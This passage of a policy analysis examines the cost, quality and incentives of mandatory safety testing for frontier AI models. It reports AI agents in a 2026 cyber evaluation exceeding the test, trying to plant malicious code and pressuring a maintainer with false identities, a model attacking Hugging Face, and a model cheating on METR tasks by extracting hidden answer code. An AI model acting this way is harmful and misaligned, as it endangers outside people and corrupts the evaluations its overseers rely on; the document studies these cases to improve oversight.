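Tests don't always stay useful long enough for the cost per model to fall to the lower figure, and strong models may already have saturated two of OpenAI's biology tests. If every developer builds its own tests, the fixed cost of each test is also spread over only a few models. Sharing a test spreads its cost over more models but gives developers more opportunity to prepare for it.

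### An annual estimate

The total annual cost of a testing duty is the number of covered models multiplied by the number of tested releases per model each year, the number of risk areas, and the cost of one evaluation. The table breaks down the cost of one evaluation, which covers one release and one risk area.

| Part | Assumed cost | How calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | $80,000 | About eight runs at PaperBench's price |
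| Engineers | $120,000 | Three people for four weeks |
| Domain experts | $75,000 | Ten people for five days |
| Security and paperwork | $75,000 | Round figure |
| Total | $350,000 | |

The forecast to the end of 2028 described earlier implies about 38 new models a year above 10^25 FLOP. With 40 models, two tested releases of each (the launch and one major update) and the four risk areas in the EU's Code of Practice, the calculation is

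40 × 2 × 4 × $350,000 = $112 million a year.

That comes to 320 evaluations, or $2.8 million for each model. Cottier also puts the cost of thoroughly evaluating AI capabilities at millions of dollars a year, so the size of the estimate is at least plausible.

A developer that builds its own tests would pay more. If it spends $2 million on tests for the four areas and $1.5 million on a laboratory trial, and both remain useful for two years, this adds $1.75 million a year. The next table compares the bill with the cost of training the model. It uses $100 million for a frontier company, the top of Hugging Face's range, and $7 million for a model at 10^25 FLOP, which is Heim and Koessler's figure.

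| Developer | Training cost | Tests, repeated costs only | Tests, with its own fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier company | $100 million | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| Just above 10^25 FLOP | $7 million | 40% | 65% |

The small developer's percentages are probably too high, because the $7 million covers only hardware for the final training run. If salaries and earlier experiments tripled its costs, the repeated tests would come to about 13% of that total. The frontier company's share would also fall if its training cost more than $100 million.

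The estimate depends most on how much the law requires. Leaving out the update would halve the recurring costs. Spending $500,000 on computation for the cyber tests would raise the yearly cost per model from $2.8 million to about $3.6 million. Running a new laboratory trial for every release would more than double the $2.8 million, to about $5.9 million.

Cheaper computation will make the small developer's problem worse. At the rate Heim and Koessler estimate, the $7 million training run will cost $3.5 million after about two years. Most of the testing bill is for labor, so it won't fall as fast. If it stayed at $2.8 million, the tests would cost 80% as much as the training run.

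### Public money and the supply of evaluators

When a government tests a model itself, taxpayers pay much of the cost. AISI has a budget of £66 million a year. Its parent department reported in July that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had over 100 technical staff (DSIT 2026).

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far less money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, and that it recently changed its name to CAISSI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. This ratio is lower largely because Transformer counts half of a $10 million government loan that CAISI is spending over two years.

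Several proposals would increase that budget:

- The Trump administration has asked for $27 million for the 2027 fiscal year, and for 34 new AI posts across the wider programme, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).
- A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would provide $20 million a year. He thinks the center will eventually need nearer $100 million, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported.
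- In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations asked Congress for an increase without naming an amount.

Obernolte's figure is close to the $112 million calculated above, but this is weak support for either number. He withdrew an amendment for $100 million because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need, and CAISI does more than test models. OpenAI has also asked for more public money for CAISI. Public testing could save OpenAI some money, although it would also give the government more knowledge of its models.

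Even with enough money, hiring evaluators takes time. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the people CAISI needs could easily earn more in private companies. In the estimate above, each evaluation takes 12 weeks of engineering time, so 320 evaluations take 3,840 weeks. At 46 working weeks a year, that requires about 83 engineers, not counting the domain experts. The British institute's entire technical staff is only slightly larger, and many of them do research.

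By May 2026, CAISI had reported completing more than 40 evaluations (Jordamøn, 2026, *LLMs on Lockdown*). That number doesn't measure its capacity for full evaluations, since an evaluation may be anything from one benchmark to months of work. At $350,000 per full evaluation, its $10 million a year would pay for 28, enough to test seven releases in all four risk areas if it spent the money on nothing else.

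Anthropic concedes that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist, but its proposal would require developers to start engaging an evaluator within six months of the law's passage. Anthropic suggests using government money or a common industry fund to help new evaluators start and to keep them financially independent of the companies they review. If demand rose before enough evaluators were trained, prices would rise, and the richest developers could reserve the best evaluators first. A common fund could prevent some of this if large companies paid for most of it and a public body decided which models the evaluators tested first.

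### Whether the costs favour large companies

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for compulsory outside audits of models above a compute threshold and for governments to have the power to block dangerous ones. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that the proposal looked like "a market leader that wants to freeze the market" (*Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’*, 2026). He admitted that such a motive is difficult to prove.

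Whatever Amodei's motive, required tests would take a larger share of a small company's budget, because a test costs about the same for a company of any size. The leading developers also run many of these tests already, so a law requiring them would add little to Anthropic's costs, while a new competitor would have to pay the full $2.8 million and hire staff Anthropic already has.

Transformer replies that a compute threshold protects start-ups, which would otherwise have to test every model. It expects only a handful of the largest developers to have to comply if the threshold rises slowly, but a threshold fixed at 10^25 FLOP does not rise. The argument is a good reply to someone who wants a law without a compute threshold, but it is less convincing against someone who wants no compulsory testing.

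The financial conditions in Anthropic's proposal ($500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending) address the problem more directly. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $2.8 million is less than 0.6% of sales, and even $4.55 million, with its own fixed costs included, is about 0.9%. The developer with a $7 million training run would almost certainly be exempt under the proposal, but it would have to pay under the EU's AI Act, which sets no financial condition for its testing duty.

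A law that uses compute alone is therefore much more open to the charge of favouring incumbents than Anthropic's version is. Even Anthropic's version could have indirect effects. For instance, exempt companies might have to buy the tests anyway if large customers began to insist on independently tested models. Delay could matter more than the fees, because a challenger with one product has nothing to sell while it waits, whereas an established company can keep selling its previous model.

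### Open-weight developers

A developer that publishes its model's weights may earn little from the model directly, because anyone can run it without paying the developer. This makes the cost of testing harder to recover from customers. The financial conditions help such a developer if its total AI revenue and research spending are low. For instance, they would exempt a developer with $200 million in revenue and $600 million in research spending, even if it trained a model with 10^26 FLOP.

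That exemption is riskier than exempting a company that sells access through its own servers. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot withdraw the model or make users keep its filters. A revenue condition measures whether a developer can pay for a test, not how much damage its untested model could do. If legislators want to spare poorer open-weight developers the expense but still have their models tested, someone else has to pay, most likely the government or a common fund.

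A proper test may also cost more for an open-weight model, because users can fine-tune it to remove refusals and add skills, and evaluators should try that too. Once the weights are published, though, any laboratory with enough computing power can test them without asking permission, and several can share the work, but by then it is too late for the tests to prevent the release.

For open-weight developers, the result may cost more than the test. If evaluators cannot rule out a dangerous capability, a company that controls access to its model can still release it with precautionary safeguards. An open-weight developer has few safeguards that users can't remove, so it may have to keep the weights private and lose most of what it spent on training.

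### When a test causes harm

Some of the burden falls on people who have nothing to do with the model. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation in July 2026 in which the institute gave AI agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to see the most the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure one of its maintainers, but a human reviewer rejected the code.

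AISI found no evidence of real harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI catalogued, mostly in one sustained sequence, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The rate of 10 in 122 is a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur in other tests, because there were so few independent cases.

There was another incident that summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, as FedScoop reported. In August, Anthropic announced that it had temporarily halted external cyber evaluations.

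The British institute stopped every run within about an hour of its security alert and cut its own staff's access to the most capable models. It then had to review the transcripts, notify the people affected, begin an audit of earlier evaluations and start arranging an independent review by METR. It is building tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent during a test. It is also adding checks that each task is solvable, because errors in some instructions had led agents to treat going outside the test as the only way to succeed. These measures add a fixed cost for the new systems and a recurring cost for staff to watch the runs. They may also make the tests less realistic.

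The price of a test should include the damage it might do. If one cyber evaluation in 1,000 causes $50 million of damage to outsiders, the expected damage is $50,000 per evaluation, which would raise the assumed price of $350,000 by a seventh. With the 80 cyber evaluations a year included in the estimate above, such an accident would happen about once every 12 years. The companies and volunteers whose systems the agents reached would bear the loss. Unless the law made the developer or the evaluator liable, neither would have to count that loss when deciding how much to spend on containment.

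## How burden changes the quality of the tests

Even testers who want the right answer can run short of time, money or attention, and whatever they leave out usually lowers the quality of the test. Quality depends on the test's sensitivity and its relevance, which is how closely the tested skill matches the one that would cause harm. For example, a multiple-choice virology exam can measure textbook knowledge reliably but reveal little about whether a novice could do the laboratory work.

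Readers of a negative result often can't tell how good the test was, because a thorough test and a rushed one can both find nothing. In an earlier example, a negative result from a test with 60% sensitivity lowered the chance that a model was dangerous from 40% to about 22%. If a smaller budget halves the sensitivity to 30%, a negative result lowers that chance only to about 33%.

### What a larger budget finds

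The clearest spending figures come from mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. The test shows how much a result can depend on the budget, though it doesn't measure anything dangerous. For each problem, a model must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the argument. It gets one attempt and can use up to $300 of computation and 72 hours.

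A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, for $218 and $247. Four other models solved none. Every failed attempt ran out of budget, so the test showed only that these models couldn't solve those problems for $300.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, and the number of problems it solved rose from two to five. The computation for all the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run. The successful attempts on the three additional problems cost between $363 and $1,384, all above the original limit.

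These results don't isolate the effect of budget, because Epoch AI also varied the software around the model and made more attempts on some problems than on others. It doesn't count the extra solutions towards Astra's score. Astra solved one of its first two problems six times, at costs from $47 to $271, so a lucky $300 attempt might have solved one of the harder ones.

Extra attempts make the result depend less on luck. If a model succeeds in a share q of attempts, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

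1 − (1 − q)^n.

Astra solved two of the extra problems in one attempt out of three. If its true success rate on such a problem is a third, a tester has a 33% chance of seeing at least one success with one attempt, 70% with three, and 96% with eight.

Repeating an attempt helps only if the budget for each one is large enough for it to succeed. With $1,200, a tester could make four attempts at $300 or three at $400. Astra's cheapest solution to an extra problem cost $363, so only the $400 budget could have covered it. In AISI's cyber tests, models similarly solved some tasks only after using many times the institute's old token limit.

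More attempts also bring diminishing returns. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 difficult problems in each of two runs and eight across both, so the second run raised the total by a third. But after running the ordinary GPT-5 model 32 times on FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI ruled out the possibility that 100 more attempts would solve many more. Once repetition yields few new solutions, a tester would do better to spend the money on better tools or longer attempts.

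Results also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them through a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. A score of two out of 68 was therefore a poor guide to what would be possible two months later. The solutions didn't necessarily come from Astra, so they don't show what it could have done with a larger budget.

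Tests for dangerous capabilities should reflect what an attacker would be willing to spend. A test limited to $300 per task is weak evidence of what someone could do with $1,400 or ten attempts. Anthropic has moved towards this view in its rules. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework, the original version gave specific figures, such as using 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced them with a general requirement to match the effort it would expect from adversaries.

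If the 1% referred to training compute, it would have come to $1 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, about three times the $320,000 that computation for all four risk areas would cost at the price assumed earlier. The new standard is more relevant to the danger, but outsiders will find it harder to check than a percentage because it depends on a judgement about what criminals would spend.

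### Time between tests, and time for each one

Early company policies set fixed intervals for retesting. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It also required one every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. Under its first Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

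In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It explained in its change log that the shorter interval had pushed teams to evaluate frequently rather than test more comprehensively and improve their methods. In a statement at the time, Anthropic said that it wanted to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". It disclosed that its latest evaluations had finished three days late because the teams were still improving their elicitation, and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.

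Anthropic thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. This is the company's own account, and a company might prefer a looser schedule for other reasons, but the account is more believable because Anthropic was admitting to shortcomings in its own tests. Weak elicitation also matters less when a model is far below a capability threshold, because the model would still score below it on a much better test.

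A longer interval has a cost, because a model can gain a dangerous capability between tests. Suppose that a capability appears at a random time, that tests take place every L months, and that each one finds the capability with probability s. The next test comes L/2 months later on average, and each miss adds another L months. The average delay before anyone finds the capability is therefore

L/2 + L(1 − s)/s.

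In a hypothetical example, a test with 50% sensitivity run every three months detects a dangerous capability after an average delay of 4.5 months. A test run every six months needs 80% sensitivity to match that. At 90% its delay falls to about 3.7 months, but at 60% it rises to seven. Doubling the interval therefore shortens the delay only if testers use the extra time to make the test much more sensitive.

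The formula assumes that one miss doesn't make the next more likely. If a test misses a capability because the testers never let the model use a web browser, repeating the test every three months will keep missing that capability, which is a reason to favour the slower, better test.

Anthropic's policy no longer sets a fixed retest interval. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months covering all its public models and some internal ones, with evaluation results for each. It must also analyse a new public model separately if that model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it has 30 days to analyse that model too.

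Reports are three to six months apart, but the policy lets Anthropic decide how often to repeat the underlying tests. Version 3.4 also lets each report describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic said this would make it easier to be thorough, because staff would not have to add recent changes at short notice. Its reason in 2024 was similar.

Other companies use various triggers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of 12 companies as they stood in December 2025:

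- OpenAI applied its framework to every frontier model it planned to release, and to significant changes such as publishing the weights.
- Google DeepMind assessed each new frontier model at its first release, and later versions if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better.
- Microsoft ran a preliminary check at least every six months, with deeper tests for models that showed frontier capabilities.
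- Naver, a South Korean company, aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold.

Tests triggered by releases come due just when a company is trying to launch, and the workload grows as releases become more frequent. OpenAI's releases in July, September and November 2026 left its testers about two months to test each generation, even if they started as soon as they finished the previous one.

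In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and one of them called the change reckless (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). When a journalist asked about it, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework.

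These articles all relay one report based on unnamed sources, so they count as a single piece of evidence. The report suggests that competition was reducing the time for tests, but not that any test missed a danger as a result. Some of these cuts may have been harmless, since evaluators can run an automated question set far more quickly than a new kind of test they are still designing. Developing better prompts or running a trial with human participants is much harder to fit into a week. Outside testers sometimes get more time, and SecureBio started three weeks before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra.

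### Cheaper substitutes

When the most relevant test is too slow or expensive, evaluators often use an easier one. In biology, that usually means asking the model questions instead of watching people try laboratory work with its help. Anthropic (2026) said in February that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so those tests could no longer show whether the risk was low or high.

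Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial but found the results ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Evaluators therefore have to choose between thorough tests with this delay and quick tests that are too easy.

METR faces a similar problem with long software tasks. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Length is defined by how long the task takes a skilled person, so METR needs a human time for each task. In January 2026, it expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It had measured human times for only five of those 31 long tasks (16%), compared with six of the 14 in the old collection (43%).

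When METR has no reliable human completion time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or a time from quality checks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This saves a lot of money, because the alternative is paying skilled people to work on each task for a day or more. But if experts estimate 20 hours for tasks that take 10, a model that completes half of them will appear to have a time horizon of 20 hours instead of 10.

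The extra tasks made the results more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. A larger set of tasks with some estimated times can be better than a small set with measured times, as long as the estimates aren't wrong in the same direction. METR also acknowledged that it had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do.

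METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways, each treating cheating attempts differently.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
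| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If a law had set a capability threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours, the model would have fallen below it under METR's standard method, which counts cheating attempts as failures, and above it if those attempts were counted as successes or left out. Counting them as failures understates the model's ability if it could have done the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model for finding holes in the test, a different skill that may be relevant to cyberattacks. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

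METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors in software and research, based on the general trend in AI and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. That judgment may well be right, but METR had to rely on less direct evidence because its own test had failed. A shortage of money doesn't explain the cheating, but more long tasks and better protection against exploits would probably have left METR with enough honest attempts to narrow the range.

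Evaluators also save money on marking. Experts take a long time to check a mathematical proof written in ordinary language, so Epoch AI's Erdős test accepts only proofs that a computer can check. An earlier 18-page proof by an OpenAI model became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a result not yet in Lean's standard library. A model could therefore solve a problem and still fail the test because it couldn't translate its proof for $300. Tests for dangerous capabilities can have the same flaw, for instance if automatic marking accepts only one form of a correct answer.

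### Attention

Testers who keep finding nothing may also become less alert. In experiments published in 2005 by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, people searching images for a target missed it far more often when it was rare than when it was common. One plausible reason is that people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner, or need stronger evidence before they report a find.

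If AI evaluators behave the same way, a low compute threshold could make the tests worse as well as more numerous. In an earlier example, 30 models crossed the threshold and only one was dangerous, so a reviewer might see many harmless models before the dangerous one. If a test draws out a capability 80% of the time and a fresh reviewer recognises it in 95% of those cases, the overall sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. If boredom lowers the reviewer's recognition rate to 75%, the sensitivity falls to 60%.

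There are good reasons to doubt that the effect is this large in AI evaluations. Someone searching images makes many quick decisions alone, while an AI evaluation takes days or weeks and usually involves a team. Boredom doesn't affect automated grading. Positive or uncertain results in biology and cyber are also no longer rare among the strongest models, so the people evaluating those models have reason to stay alert.

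The comparison fits best where people read long records of an agent's actions to see why it failed or whether an apparent success was real. Broken tools and faulty environments were common in the tests that Hugging Face described, so a tired reviewer could easily dismiss a real near-success as another fault. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens. A laboratory could measure it by adding a few records with known successes to a reviewer's pile and counting how many the reviewer misses.

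### How a mandate could raise quality

A well-designed testing duty could give evaluators money, time and access that they lack today, and set a minimum standard for companies that now test lightly. The argument so far rests on the assumption that a duty adds work without adding resources.

Of the 12 voluntary company policies that METR compared, only seven included an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during evaluations. The policies of Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA did not. A company without this commitment can run a weak test and still follow its policy. However, METR compared written policies rather than the companies' actual testing, and some of the five may never have trained a frontier model.

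The EU's Code of Practice goes further by requiring signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, adapting the computation, tools, prompts and fine-tuning so that they don't underestimate the model's capabilities. Some of Anthropic's 2024 evaluations lacked techniques that were already basic then, such as step-by-step reasoning, and an evaluation without them would be hard to defend under this standard.

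A law could also protect the time that evaluators need. A company that spends an extra month on tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. If every covered developer has to allow the same minimum testing period, none of them gains an advantage over the others by cutting it short, although exempt companies still might. The delay still costs each covered developer money.

For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI chose to give METR the model's raw written reasoning and a "railfree" version alongside the final one. A law could give evaluators a right to this access, so they wouldn't have to negotiate it for each model. METR argues that some questions require even more. For example, outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems to check that a model hasn't learned to evade its developer's monitoring.

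Public money can make individual tests cheaper and better. AISI developed Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations. METR has switched to Inspect from its own system, and Epoch AI used it for the Erdős test. Each organisation can spend less on basic software and more on the tasks. AISI developed Inspect without any law requiring tests, so a government could pay for shared tools whether or not it made testing compulsory.

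Shared testing tools don't always bring out a model's full capabilities. When METR ran the same tasks on its old system and on Inspect, two of the five models did significantly better on the old one. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes on the old system and 78 minutes on Inspect. The differences were small compared with METR's margins of error, but a law that required everyone to use one system could cause every test to miss the same capabilities.

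Whether a mandate helps also depends on how many evaluations it requires. The 320 evaluations a year estimated earlier would require 83 engineers, with 12 weeks of engineering time for each evaluation. If only 40 engineers were available, each evaluation would get less than six weeks. A government could maintain quality by requiring fewer evaluations or by training more engineers before the mandate took effect.

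Fixed rules can also stay in force after they stop being useful. If a law in 2023 had required full evaluations every three months, Anthropic would have had to follow that schedule even after concluding that it made the tests worse. The EU's Code avoids this by requiring a full assessment only before release and whenever the developer has to update its risk report. It allows lighter tests in between, at intervals that suit the model.

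## Incentives and credibility

A test can also be weak because the people involved benefit when it finds nothing. A developer whose model tests negative avoids paying for safeguards and can release on schedule. An evaluator that the developer pays is more likely to keep its client. A regulator avoids a fight with a company that knows the model far better than the regulator's staff do. If the result is wrong, most of the harm falls on the public, who had no say in choosing the tester.

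A developer can weaken a dangerous-capability test without lying. It may choose the easier of two benchmarks, use a standard prompt instead of searching for a better one, or stop after a few failed attempts. It can give a defensible reason for each choice, so outsiders will struggle to tell a deliberately weak test from one that ran short of time or money.

### How a testing duty can reward not looking

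With S, H and p standing as before for the cost of safeguards, the expected harm without them and the probability of the capability, let b be the share of the harm that the developer expects to bear itself, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. If a better test raises sensitivity by Δs, the developer's expected costs change by

p × Δs × (S − bH).

With each extra detection, the developer pays for safeguards but avoids its share of the harm. At the earlier values of S = 50 and H = 1,000, the developer loses money on a better test unless it expects to bear more than 5% of the harm. Society gains because the harm avoided (1,000) is far greater than the cost of safeguards (50). The formula leaves out the price of the better test, which would make the developer even more reluctant.

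A compute threshold removes part of the incentive problem, because the developer has to test its model regardless of what it expects to find. But the safeguards the developer must add still depend on the result, so it can gain by testing badly.

A law that requires precaution by default when test results are unclear removes this advantage only if someone other than the developer judges the evidence. Otherwise, the developer can satisfy the law with a weak test.

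Deadlines can create a similar motive. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would require an evaluation by CAISI, the US government's testing centre, before release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI could not block the release, and that the developer could release the model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. A developer would then benefit from slow testing. With a 30-day deadline, for example, a company that took three weeks to answer the testers' questions would leave them nine days.

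Developers also have reasons to test thoroughly for dangerous capabilities. A disaster caused by a model they had declared safe could ruin them, and a high score on a cyber test can attract customers who want to defend their systems. Some have published unwelcome results despite the financial motive not to, as OpenAI did when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber capability. But these reports come from companies that journalists and governments watch closely, so they are weak evidence of how a less prominent developer would behave.

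Even a non-profit evaluator that accepts no fee from developers needs their permission to study an unreleased model, and it could lose access to the next one if its report is harsh. Evaluators can also be biased towards finding dangers, since an organisation that raises money to study AI dangers gets more attention when it finds one. Khan warns that a regulatory agency that keeps updating its own standards is open to influence from the most technically capable party before it, which will usually be a developer.

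### Penalties, honest reporting and retests

The framework Anthropic published in June 2026 would let a government agency seek fines from developers that skip required evaluations. The fines would grow with repeated violations and with the developer's worldwide revenue. It would also ban intentionally false or misleading statements about the tests.

A fine for skipping a test gives the developer a reason to run one, but not to run a good one. One version of Anthropic's plan partly addresses this by letting the agency also act if the outside evaluator had a conflict of interest, lacked the right skills, or did not get enough time or access. The agency would then have to decide how much time and access is enough, which is much harder than checking whether a test took place.

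Employees often know which tests a company cut short or which results it omitted. Anthropic would require anonymous channels for reporting concerns, and would ban retaliation and contracts that stop staff from going to the authorities. A dispute at OpenAI shows why the details of such protections matter. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

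Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, staff who don't know what they may share with an evaluator will probably share less. A document can be both a trade secret and evidence of a danger, so a law that protects honest reporting must specify whether secrecy or disclosure takes priority.

Retests can reveal capabilities that nobody inside the company looked for. Suppose a regulator retests a share r of released models, each retest has a probability d of finding a capability the developer missed, and the developer then pays a fine F. Missing the capability then costs the developer bH + rdF instead of bH. If the developer expects to bear 1% of the harm, bH is 10, which is 40 less than the cost of safeguards. If the regulator retests one model in five and d is 60%, the fine has to exceed 40 / (0.2 × 0.6), or about 333, before the developer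 gains from running a better test. This is nearly seven times the cost of the safeguards. If the regulator retests every model, a fine of 67 is enough.

This calculation treats an accidental failure to detect a dangerous capability the same as a deliberate one. A regulator could fine only developers whose testing methods fell below a published standard, but it would then have to examine those methods as well as its own findings.

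### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence on paid inspectors comes from factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. State rules required these plants to submit a yearly pollution audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The researchers and the state regulator moved about half the plants, chosen at random, to a different system.

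| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | Random assignment |
| Payment | By the plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | From a central pool, fixed at 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | None | Unannounced repeat measurements of 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | From the second year |
| False reports of compliance | 29% | About 6% |

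A full audit cost about 40,000 rupees, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment. Auditors under the usual system charged an average of 24,000 rupees, so many probably didn't take all the measurements they reported. Many of their false readings fell just below the legal limit, where they would attract little attention.

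The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more accurately for plants in the reformed one, so better auditors taking the reformed jobs can't explain the improvement.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% cut in emissions. The dirtiest plants accounted for the whole reduction. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had evidence that the extreme readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by 2.7 percentage points from 57%, too little to distinguish from chance.

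The regulator's penalties help to explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when a reading was more than ten times the limit. Accurate audits changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. An honest AI evaluation would similarly do little to restrain a developer if its result had no legal consequences.

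Gujarat already had rules against bad auditors. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could inspect at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not inspect the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports, but they had little reason to worry because their work received very little oversight.

The researchers introduced the experiment's four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed, though they doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much. They also measured only two years, and the effect could fade if the people making the repeat measurements began to collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state.

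### What differs for AI

Random assignment works best with a large pool of evaluators. Khan puts the number of leading AI developers at roughly five, and few organisations can evaluate their models. If three evaluators are qualified to test for biological weapons capabilities, each has a one in three chance of being assigned to any particular developer. The developer can't dismiss its assigned evaluator, but the evaluator may still want the developer's help with its next research project.

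An evaluator must learn how a company's models and internal systems work, so changing evaluators every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

AI test results are also harder to check than pollution readings. In Gujarat, a second team could visit the same chimney or drain within a couple of weeks and measure the same pollutants with the same equipment. But two competent AI testing teams can disagree because one found a better prompt. If the second team copies the first team's method exactly, it checks whether the first team reported its results honestly, but not whether the method could have found the capability.

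AI testing does have one advantage over wastewater testing, because a developer can store an exact copy of the model it released. A regulator could retest that copy a year later with better tools and learn what the original evaluators missed. The retest would come too late to affect the release, but it would help show which evaluators to trust.

A regulator could also test the evaluators directly. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. For AI, the regulator could train a harmless hidden skill into a model, give the model to several evaluators and see which ones find it. The results would help measure the evaluators' sensitivity, which is normally very hard to observe. However, a planted skill may be easier or harder to find than a naturally acquired one.

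### Remedies proposed in 2026

Recent American proposals use parts of the Gujarat reform. *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters story published by CNA and based on Politico's reporting, describes the draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress in October. The table compares the bill with three other proposals.

| Proposal | Choice of evaluator | Payment | Other protection |
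|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | Developer engages one; government could assign highly rated evaluators at random | Government money or a common industry fund are options | Evaluators declare their interests and can publish criticism |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | From evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce | Developer may pay, if the fee does not depend on the outcome | Evaluators report imminent dangers within 72 hours |
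| FRONTIER Act | Largest developers choose a licensed verifier | Developer | Verifier can lose its licence and reports directly to the government |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | CAISI tests before release; developer hires a yearly auditor | Government for the tests, developer for the audit | A public body does the testing |

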